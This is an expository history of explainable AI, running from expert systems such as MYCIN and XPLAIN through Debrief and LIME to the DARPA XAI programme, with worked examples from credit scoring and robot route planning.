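# Explainable AI as a research field: its history, its concepts and why it centred on supervised learning

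## What explainable AI tries to explain

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the outputs and workings of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. Many writers call the same aim "interpretability", though some distinguish the two terms. The systems range from formulas that score loan applications to robots that navigate buildings on their own, and a request for an explanation means something different in each case.

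Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a scoring program gave the application too low a score, and the applicant asks why. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) suggest telling her that her income was £30,000 a year and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Lenders in the United States also have to give reasons, though shorter ones. The sample refusal letter for credit scoring in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US financial regulator, lists four reasons for a low score: too few bank references, the applicant's occupation, too little experience with credit, and the number of recent inquiries to a credit bureau.

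The lender must name factors that the system actually scored, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The lender also has some choice in which factors it names. It can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and report where she fell furthest behind. The two comparisons may produce different lists.

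*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a robot that has to drive across a building quickly, without hitting things or intruding on the people who work there. It takes a roundabout path, and someone who expected it to go straight asks why it didn't. The robot's answer is that the direct route would have been five minutes shorter but would have raised the expected number of collisions by 0.4, and its planning program gives more weight to the added collisions than to the time saved.

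Both questions contain a hidden comparison. The psychologist Denis Hilton, whom *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes, held that every why-question has an unspoken "rather than" in it. The loan applicant takes the bank's rule as given and asks which facts in her file would have had to be different, whereas the robot's questioner takes the building and its obstacles as given and asks what would have happened after a different action. People could also ask what a robot would have done in another situation, but according to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), they typically ask why it did one thing instead of another, and they ask when its plan departs from the one they expected. An answer for the applicant can stay within the contents of her file, while an answer about the robot's detour has to predict a journey that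 never took place.

### Models, training and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input $x$, say an applicant's income, occupation and credit history, and returns an output $f(x)$, say the chance that she will repay. Training is the automatic search for good parameter values. The CFPB's sample letter describes training in plain terms for the refused applicant: the points for each item in her application come from an analysis of how large numbers of earlier customers repaid.

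That is supervised learning, which means fitting a function to examples whose right answers are already known. Write the examples as pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x_i$ is a past customer's file and $y_i$ records whether that customer repaid. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong an output is. Training then looks, within some family of functions $F$, for the one with the smallest average error:

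$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

A model whose output is a category, such as "will repay" or "will default", is a classifier. Training a model to minimise its average error on past examples is usually called empirical risk minimisation. This procedure assumes that the examples are independent of one another and come from the same distribution, an assumption that Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, describes as characteristic of supervised learning. In lending, this means that one customer's file has no influence on the next and that future applicants resemble past ones. Without some such assumption, a low average error on past customers would be a poor guide to the error on new ones.

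The family $F$ can be simple, such as points tables, where each fact about the applicant adds or subtracts a fixed amount and anyone can check the result by hand. Neural networks are a much richer family. They consist of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the output to the next layer. The weights are the parameters. Training measures the error on some examples, works out how a slight change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. These steps are repeated many times. "Deep learning" means training networks with many layers.

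Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and an individual weight generally has no meaning a person could put into words. Wachter and colleagues describe the inside of such a system as potentially millions of interdependent variables, which they consider extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a form she could reason with. Deep learning's success in the mid-2010s gave XAI its present urgency, as Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) recount for the French data protection authority in *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning*. They add that after more than ten years, none of the field's many methods has achieved consensus.

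A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings are either hidden from them or too complex to follow. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, but it helps little when a model has millions of parameters. A recent European case involved both secrecy and complexity. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a company cannot use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to withhold an explanation. It also held that simply handing over the algorithm would not count as an explanation, because the person has to be able to understand which of their data the firm used, and how.

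One can also explain a decision without looking inside the program that made it. The sentence about £30,000 and £45,000 explains a refusal, and one can produce it just by running the scoring program on altered versions of the application and seeing when the result changes.

### Agents that learn by trial

The robot's problem does not fit supervised learning well, because no one has a list of situations labelled with the right move. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. The learner, called an agent, acts in an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$ (where the robot is, how fast it is going) and the agent takes an action $a$ (drive to the next junction, slow down). The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, called the transition function, and the agent receives a numerical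 reward $r(s, a)$. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) uses the standard name for this set-up, the Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may fix one action per state or give each action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Following a policy produces a chain of states and actions, and the rewards along the chain add up to the return:

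$$G = r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2, a_2) + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the sum. Bekkemoen gives several reasons for discounting, including that distant rewards are less certain and that a bounded sum is mathematically convenient. If no single reward exceeds $R_{max}$, the discounted sum cannot exceed $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, even for an agent that runs forever.

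Transitions involve chance, and the policy often does too, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. RL therefore looks for the optimal policy, which is the one with the highest expected return. A policy's expected return is the average over all the chains it could produce. A reward may arrive long after the action that led to it.

For explanation the most useful quantity is probably the action value. In words, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. As a formula:

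$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a\right]$$

In a small worked example of the detour, the robot is at a fork and loses 1 point for each minute of travel and 20 for each collision. The trip ends at the goal, so discounting is unnecessary and $\gamma$ can be 1. The long way takes 15 minutes with 0.1 expected collisions, and the short way takes 10 minutes with 0.5. These totals are invented, but the differences between them, five minutes and 0.4 collisions, come from Sukkerd and colleagues. Then $Q(\text{fork}, \text{long}) = -15 - 2 = -17$ and $Q(\text{fork}, \text{short}) = -10 - 10 = -20$, so the robot should take the long way. If it loses only 10 points per collision, the values become −16 and −15, and it should take the short way. The two routes score the same at 12.5 points per collision, which is the 5 points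 lost to extra travel divided by the 0.4 collisions avoided.

So a full answer to "why the detour?" needs both a forecast of what each route leads to and the weights that somebody chose. The action values show neither. A person who sees only that the detour scores −17 and the short way −20 can't tell whether the short way is slow, dangerous or both.

This robot, however, is a planner and did not learn by trial. Its designers supplied the map, the obstacle densities and the costs, and a program computed the best route from them, so it can produce the figures for minutes and collisions on request. An RL agent typically starts without the transition probabilities. In Q-learning, a classic RL algorithm that Saulières describes, the agent keeps an estimate of the best achievable action value for each state and action. After every step, it shifts the estimate a little towards the reward it just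 received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. When there are too many states for a table of such estimates, a neural network can replace the table. This combination is called deep reinforcement learning, and its action values come out of a black box.

### Who asks, and what they want

A model that does well on its tests may still need explaining. Bekkemoen argues that training optimises one quantity, such as accuracy or return, while the people who use the system care about things that no one can fully write into that quantity, such as fairness or decent behaviour when conditions change. It therefore matters a good deal who those people are.

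According to Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, developers want explanations mainly for quality assurance, meaning testing, debugging and making the system more robust. Bekkemoen cites an example of the faults developers look for, in which researchers found that an image classifier could use a watermark on a picture to decide what the picture showed. Accuracy scores won't reveal this fault if the test images carry the same watermark. Preece and colleagues count theorists as a separate group because they are more interested in how deep networks work in general than in whether a particular product works.

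Users must decide what to do with a system's output. A loan officer, for example, wants to know whether to follow the score, and perhaps how to defend the decision afterwards. Users need what *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) calls "appropriate trust", which must include distrust when the system is wrong. Sukkerd and colleagues built their experiment on this idea. They asked participants to judge whether the robot's route was the best available for a stated set of preferences. Participants who saw the contrastive explanations judged correctly more often and with more confidence.

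The people affected by a decision may never use the system that made it. For them, Wachter and colleagues propose that explanations have three aims: to help them understand the decision, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what to change to get a better result next time. The US refusal letter partly serves the first aim but hardly serves the third, because it cites "length of residence" without giving a number. In 2017 the same three researchers wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but in 2025 the CJEU ruled that a person in the Austrian customer's position is entitled to one. The court suggested that an appropriate explanation could be to tell the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had recommended.

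Regulators and auditors want explanations they can check. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper on financial supervision, treat explainability as essential for transparency, accountability, compliance and consumer trust, and warn that deep learning and large language models are often difficult to explain. Such checks call for formal, thorough documentation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that this can conflict with the simplicity that end-users look for and the efficiency that developers want.

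Other writers divide the groups differently. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) reports a scheme that separates deployers, the organisations that put a system into service, from its users, and finds that the scheme corresponds to the roles in the EU's AI Act. Earlier work by Preece and colleagues also included the people whose data trained the system. In the loan case, these are past customers, who may have their own reasons to ask what happened to their repayment records.

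According to Preece and colleagues, developers, theorists and people concerned with ethics and policy wrote the vast majority of the explainable AI literature, and users generally did not contribute. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* adds that researchers often designed explanation algorithms without a particular setting in mind, or mainly to help other developers and researchers inspect their models. It is therefore unclear how well those algorithms suit the loan officer, let alone the applicant.

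The field's best-known tools, such as LIME and SHAP, explain one prediction of a fixed function. LIME and SHAP score how much each input feature contributed to an output, and Saulières notes that researchers originally used them on classifiers. Research on explaining AI goes back to the early 1970s, but a separate literature on explaining agents that learn to act over time developed only recently. Bekkemoen reports that few studies on explaining such agents existed before 2017, and knows of no survey of them before 2020.

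## Explanation in expert systems and early simulated agents

Explanation became a research topic in AI with expert systems. An expert system applies specialists' knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to a narrow range of problems. The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. A doctor answered its questions about a patient, and the program worked out which organisms were probably causing the infection and which drugs to give.

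MYCIN's explanations started as a debugging aid. According to the project's history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the researchers agreed that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added a second one, HOW.

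### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

A MYCIN rule joins a set of conditions to a conclusion and has a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Under one rule, a gram-negative result on a laboratory stain and a round shape are strong evidence (0.8) that an organism is *Neisseria*. The program works backwards from a goal, such as the identity of the organism. It looks up the rules that conclude something about that goal and makes each of their conditions a new goal. If no rule can settle a condition, it asks the doctor. It records every goal in a tree, with the rules it tried and whether they succeeded.

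Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which the program has asked fourteen questions and now asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. At this point the relevant branch of the tree looks like this:

identity of the organism ← Rule 003 ← category of the organism ← Rule 037 ← caught in hospital? (question 15)

When the doctor types WHY, the program prints the next goal up, which is to find the organism's category, and the rule that connects its question to that goal. Rule 037 has four conditions. The organism already meets three of them, since it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The question is about the fourth, that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that also holds, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.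 If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves one step up the chain and shows that Rule 003 uses the category to find the organism's identity.

The HOW command goes down the tree. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism was facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When she asks how it established the gram stain, it cites her answer to question 11.

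The program could also answer some questions about why it had not reached a certain decision. It looked for the rules that would have produced that decision and reported what had blocked them.

All this took fairly little work to build. The rules were made from about 60 basic components, each with an English template, so a new rule made from the same components needed no text of its own. The explanation also came from the rule that had run. A programmer who writes explanatory sentences separately can change the program and forget to update the sentences, which then no longer match the program.

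In a later survey, 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program of this kind. Almost all commercial toolkits for building expert systems copied the approach.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN as a doctoral student, wrote a program called GUIDON to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reports that he was surprised by how little the explanation facility could help a student.

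One of his examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule contained neither fact, so the program could only repeat the rule. A doctor who knows the reason also knows to ignore the rule if the infection might kill the child, since blackened teeth are less serious.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. The steps linking tetracycline to its effect on teeth are the same for every patient, so a practising doctor doesn't need to think them through each time. Clancey also saw no natural place for a justification to stop, since an account of tetracycline soon leads into the chemistry of bonding. How far to go depends on what the listener already knows. He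 wrote a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation for the rule on alcoholism was that an alcoholic is more likely to breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and is less able to fight them off.

The other missing element was strategy. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order they had been typed in. Elsewhere the order did have a purpose, but the program didn't show it. For example, the alcoholism rule required the patient to be over 17 only to prevent the program from asking whether a child drank, but on the screen this condition looked just like medical evidence about meningitis.

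Clancey's remedy was to separate the strategy from the medical rules. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger describe a reorganised version of MYCIN with a layer of "meta-rules" that mention no particular disease. One directs the program to pursue unusual causes if there are any. A separate classification of diseases lists the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis, so the program can apply the general rule to the case at hand. The program can explain its plan in terms of the present patient or as a general principle. Hasling, in *Abstract Explanations of Strategy in a Diagnostic Consultation System*, considers the general form useful for teaching.

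Clancey later recalled labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He came to think that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

### Programs that kept their reasons

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) found a similar gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it. An early version of the program could translate its own code into English. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, it reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this output is bookkeeping, and none of it states explicitly that the program is about to lower the dose.

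In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask their questions aloud, while he answered them himself. Some asked about its methods, which the program could already explain. Others asked what a term meant, such as whether "stable" kidney function could be abnormal but steady. Some wanted a justification. One asked why the dose should go down temporarily, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program couldn't give that answer, because its programmers had needed such reasons to write the code but the code could run without them.

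Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program itself and kept a record of how it had done so. Its store of medical facts included that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous disturbance of its rhythm. It also had general principles of treatment, one of which was, roughly, that if a finding and a drug both promote the same danger, the dose should be lower when the finding is present. An automatic programmer matched this principle to the facts and produced the code that checks for high calcium and lowers the dose. It produced another check by applying the same principle to low potassium.

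If a doctor later asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN looked up the facts and the principle from which it had derived that step. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) reports that the system rebuilt major portions of the Digitalis Advisor and, in his own judgement, gave better explanations than the original. He and others developed the idea further in the Explainable Expert Systems project.

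XPLAIN could justify its reasoning, while MYCIN could only repeat the steps it had taken, but XPLAIN was harder to build. Its builders needed a written theory of the subject from which a machine could derive working code. Swartout had also set aside several hard problems of automatic programming, such as what to do when a derivation reaches a dead end.

### Rules from trained networks

A trained neural network has no rules to print and no derivation to look up. In the 1990s some researchers tried to extract rules from networks after training, in some of the earliest explanation research on opaque supervised models. Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle surveyed the techniques in 1995. One family of methods translated individual units in the network into rules. Another, which they called "pedagogical", learned rules from the network's outputs without examining its internal structure.

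TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, belongs to the pedagogical family. It builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an answer. An ordinary tree-building program learns from the correct answers in the training data, and it runs short of examples as the branches multiply. TREPAN learns from the network's outputs instead, so it can generate new inputs and run them through the network when it needs more examples. It first expands the parts of the tree where doing so could most improve agreement with the network. A test in the tree can have the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which suits networks because their units add up many small pieces of evidence.

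Such a tree needs to be assessed for both accuracy and fidelity, which Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) distinguish in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Fidelity is how well the tree imitates the original model. If a tree and a network agree on 95 of 100 loan applications, the tree's fidelity on those 100 applications is 95%, even if both are wrong about many of them. For the other five applicants, the tree explains a decision that the network did not make. Even where the two agree, they may have reached the decision in different ways. The rules that MYCIN printed had produced its advice, whereas an extracted tree is a second model fitted to the first.

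### Simulated pilots and soldiers

Meanwhile, a smaller group of researchers worked on programs that acted over time. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, which answered questions on behalf of TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. The military wanted simulated forces that behaved like people, which is hard to judge from outside because a pilot's choices depend on what he believes and intends at the time.

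TacAir-Soar was rule-based, so Johnson could have printed a trace of the rules that fired. But more than 6,000 fired in a typical run, and earlier work suggested that traces gave users too much programming detail. NEOMYCIN's approach was also hard to apply, because the agent had to perceive, plan and react in real time, and researchers were still working out how to represent the knowledge involved.

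Debrief experimented instead. Suppose the agent has fired at an enemy aircraft and an instructor asks why it started using its weapons. Debrief proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It reconstructs the situation at the moment of the decision from a record of what had changed since the previous one.
2. It disconnects the pilot program from the simulator, runs it in that situation and checks that it makes the same choice.
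3. It removes facts from the situation one at a time and runs the program again. If the choice changes, the missing fact mattered.
4. It notes what the program chose instead.

This took seven altered runs for the weapons decision. The choice depended on facts such as the other aircraft being hostile and the conditions for attacking it being met. Debrief also reported that in slightly different circumstances the agent might have flown closer to the aircraft instead. The instructor could then ask why the agent believed the conditions were met, and learn that it had identified the aircraft electronically and that a surveillance plane had confirmed the identification. Debrief stored the result of each experiment, so a similar question about a later mission needed fewer runs.

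Johnson acknowledges that Debrief could fail to detect that a decision depended on the absence of something, unless the programmers had recorded the absence explicitly. Removing one fact at a time can also miss two facts that are each enough to produce the decision, since removing either one leaves the decision unchanged. Pilots from the US Naval Reserve who tried the system found its explanations very helpful for checking the agent's behaviour, but the evaluation was informal and meant to guide development, and Johnson gives no figures from it.

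Debrief's answers also cover only the causes of a decision, not its consequences. They show the instructor which facts led to the shot, and what the agent would have done had the facts been different. The robot planner in the previous section could describe what would have happened on its shorter route, but Debrief would have had to simulate the rest of the engagement to describe what would have happened if the agent had held its fire.

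Other work on agents took a simpler approach. Riley, Stone and Veloso, in *Layered Disclosure*, proposed building agents from the start to reveal their internal workings on request. van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, added explanations to Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers by giving orders to platoons, and the program breaks each order into smaller tasks. An order to clear a building is split into securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building, and the assault is split into clearing each floor and each room. With so many steps between an order and a soldier's movements, players might feel that their orders had no effect, or blame the software when they lost.

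The game logged thousands or tens of thousands of events per mission. Afterwards the player could replay the mission, click on a soldier and choose from five fixed questions about his platoon, such as what its mission was or how much ammunition it had left. The program answered by filling in a sentence with data from the log. Unlike Debrief, it ran no experiments. Early versions also answered questions about smaller units, but the developers removed them, partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine.

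The system couldn't explain why the perimeter has to be secure before the assault begins. Its task knowledge included the order of the steps but not the reason for it, just as MYCIN's rule included the age limit but not the damage to teeth that justified it. Van Lent and colleagues knew the earlier literature and suggested a remedy similar to Swartout's, in which a planner would derive the behaviour from first principles. They had not yet tested the explanations on users, and the Army's 2003 evaluation of the game included no questions about them.

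Later writers often credit this paper with the term "explainable AI". It uses both the phrase and the abbreviation XAI to name a feature in the game, but does not claim to have invented either. It lists Explainable Expert Systems among its influences, so "explainable" was already in use for this kind of program. The paper is good evidence that the term was in print by 2004, but weaker evidence that nobody had used it before. Lane, Core and colleagues kept the name for a successor system, described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*. The term became much more prominent after 2017, when the US defence research agency DARPA gave it to a programme. Clancey worked on psychological models of explanation in that programme, as he records in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

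### Why the first wave faded

According to Confalonieri and colleagues, this early work declined after the mid-1980s, when interest in expert systems fell. Agent research continued it on a small scale in the 1990s and 2000s, mostly for military uses.

Expert systems were brittle. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that their success often depended on a narrow focus, and that critics accused such systems of raising unrealistic expectations. Clancey describes how doctors in the San Francisco Bay Area began to see a form of meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organisms to the coast. A doctor who understood how the disease spreads could work that out, but MYCIN's rules did not cover this possibility.

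Expert systems also took a lot of work to fill with knowledge and to maintain. To convert MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN's form, Clancey's group spent many hours with the original authors working out what individual conditions were for. Better explanations required more work, since somebody had to supply the strategy and the medical reasons as well as the rules. Clancey worried that this would turn the expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge".

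Statistical learning avoided much of this labour. A bank with enough repayment records can train a scoring model without asking loan officers to write down rules. It is hard to say how much this advantage contributed to the decline of expert systems, compared with their own failings. Statistical learning also changed the problem of explanation. Swartout could recover the reason for a calcium check because the programmers had one in mind when they wrote it, whereas the weights in a network are set by training, without a programmer having a reason for each one.

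## How the field re-formed around classifiers after 2012

In 2012 a neural network won an annual image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that many AI researchers switched to deep learning. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, in 1,000 categories, and each program then had five guesses at the category of each new photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the winning network at the University of Toronto. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

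The Toronto network was a supervised classifier with about 60 million weights, and its input also made it harder to explain than a loan score. A loan applicant's file contains items such as income and length of residence, which a person can consider one at a time. A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixel values, and a single pixel means nothing on its own, so researchers had to draw a picture to show which parts of the input had affected the output.

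### From pictures of networks to LIME

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University made some of the first pictures of what units inside these networks respond to in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, released in 2013 and published in 2014. They traced each unit's activity back to the pixels that caused it. Units in the early layers responded to edges and colours, and units in later layers to textures and then to features such as dogs' faces. The pictures also helped with debugging. They showed that the first-layer filters in AlexNet, the 2012 Toronto network, picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller, sampled the image more densely and got a more accurate network.

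They also slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell at each position. Twenty years earlier, Johnson's Debrief had similarly removed facts from a simulated pilot's situation one at a time. In December 2013 Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford published saliency maps, pictures that show how strongly each pixel affects the score for a category.

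The grey-square test needed only the network's outputs, but the other methods needed access to its internals, and their users were mostly the people who built networks. In February 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin released LIME, which fits a simple model to a black box's outputs around one input and so needs no access to its internals. Their paper was subtitled "Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier". SHAP, the other tool that became standard, followed in 2017.

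Researchers also began to hold workshops on the subject. The International Conference on Machine Learning hosted one on human interpretability in June 2016, and the main neural networks conference hosted one on interpretable models that December. A workshop under the name XAI followed at a general AI conference in August 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) cited many such workshops at conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, also gave companies a legal reason to take an interest in the subject.

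### The surveys

Between 2018 and 2020, several surveys gave the field an outline that later papers could cite. Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues published *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* in 2018. They defined the thing to be explained as a predictor, a function that takes a list of features and returns an answer. They divided the work into four problems: explaining the whole model, explaining one outcome, inspecting some property of the model, and designing a transparent model. Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada surveyed the literature under the name XAI in the same year.

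In 2020 Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues published a longer survey that became a standard reference. They distinguished models that people can follow directly, such as linear models and decision trees, from models that need a separate explanation, such as large ensembles of trees and several kinds of neural network. The survey had no separate heading for reinforcement learning.

An agent fits Guidotti's definition if one treats its policy as a classifier, with states as inputs and actions as answers. But the definition then leaves out the rewards and everything that happens after the action, which the questioner in the robot example was asking about.

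Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which circulated from 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019, reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. Miller complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Little in his review depended on the kind of model being explained, so it applied to agents as well as to classifiers.

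### What DARPA asked for

The largest organised effort of the period began before any of these surveys. On 10 August 2016, DARPA published a call for research proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). David Gunning managed the programme, which started in May 2017 and was scheduled to run for four years.

DARPA's call opens with a short history, which cites Swartout's work on expert systems, Johnson's Debrief and the Army training game of van Lent and colleagues. It contrasts these early systems with newer methods, including deep learning and reinforcement learning, that worked better but were harder to explain.

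Gunning and Aha later explained that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because the programme drew on the psychology of explanation. The explanations were intended for end users who depend on a system's output. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes them as experts in the task but not in AI, which excludes the developers and researchers for whom most earlier tools had been useful.

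DARPA set two challenge areas. One was data analytics, in which an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches video, images and other data. Many of these are false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which recommendations to pursue. DARPA expected the main problem in this area to be supervised classification.

In the autonomy problems, an operator tests a simulated autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides which missions to trust it with. DARPA wanted the system to learn its decision policy by reinforcement learning, though the explanations could also cover planning and control programs that ran alongside the policy. DARPA was most interested in high-level decisions that would matter to the operator, and less in how the drone controlled its motors.

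In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective applicants, Gunning (2016) also described the areas as one classification problem and one reinforcement learning problem. He illustrated the need for explanations with pictures of IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz, and AlphaGo, a Go program trained partly by reinforcement learning. Applicants could choose one or both areas, and could replace the drone with something else, such as a self-driving car.

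The call suggests three technical strategies, though applicants were free to propose others:

- "Deep explanation" meant changing a deep network's design or training so that people could interpret its internal features more easily, or training a second network to produce explanations. DARPA cites Zeiler and Fergus's pictures as a small step in this direction.
- "Interpretable models" meant learning something more structured from the start. One example was a method that learns short lists of rules, which its inventors had used to predict strokes.
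- "Model induction" meant experimenting with any trained model as a black box and inferring an approximate model that people could understand. DARPA's example was LIME. TREPAN had followed the same strategy in 1996, when it built decision trees from a network's answers.

All three rested on the assumption that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain. Gunning's slides illustrate this with a chart that puts deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the less accurate but more explainable end. The chart is marked "notional", meaning that the positions are based on judgement rather than measurement.

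### The teams

DARPA expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each, according to Gunning's slides. It chose 11 teams. The table is based on Gunning and Aha's account of the teams' methods and early test problems.

| Lead organisation | Area | Approach | Early test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Deep learning, with extra networks that produce explanations | Driving, the game StarCraft II, questions about images |
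| Charles River Analytics | Both | Causal models learned by experimenting on a trained model | Atari games, StarCraft II, pedestrian detection |
| UCLA | Both | Structured graphs of scenes, events and plans | Simulated household robots, driving, video from camera networks |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Programs that leave some decisions to deep RL | Real-time strategy games |
| Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) | Autonomy | Deep networks combined with a model of human cognition | Simulated drones |
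| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | New methods for explainable RL | Simulated control tasks, the electrical grid, service robots |
| SRI International | Analytics | Deep learning with attention mechanisms | Questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN | Analytics | Concept labels for units inside a network | Questions about images and video |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Analytics | Probabilistic logic models | Activities in cooking and laboratory videos |
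| Texas A&M University | Analytics | Simple models that mimic deep ones | Social media, news and images |
| Rutgers University | Analytics | Selected training examples as explanations | Images, text and films |

Five teams worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. That made eight teams on data analytics and six on autonomy, so classification had a slightly larger share.

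Several of the analytics teams tried to connect a network's output to things a person could name or recognise. Raytheon BBN matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could give an object's two wheels and handlebars as the reason for classifying it as a bicycle. The Rutgers team chose a small set of examples that would best teach a person how the model had reached its answer, without analysing the model's internals.

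The autonomy teams had to deal with long chains of decisions. At Oregon State, a programmer wrote most of an agent's program by hand but left some choice points open, and deep reinforcement learning trained networks to make those choices. Another network then reduced each trained network to a few features that experts could label with descriptions. An interface let users search through thousands of the agent's decisions for the ones worth examining.

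Carnegie Mellon's team had the broadest ambition. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress report from the programme's first year, gives the team's goal as a new scientific discipline of explainable reinforcement learning. The team wanted to train agents whose policies people could understand, and to explain existing black-box agents. For the existing agents, it worked on questions such as which parts of the training data had most influenced a particular choice.

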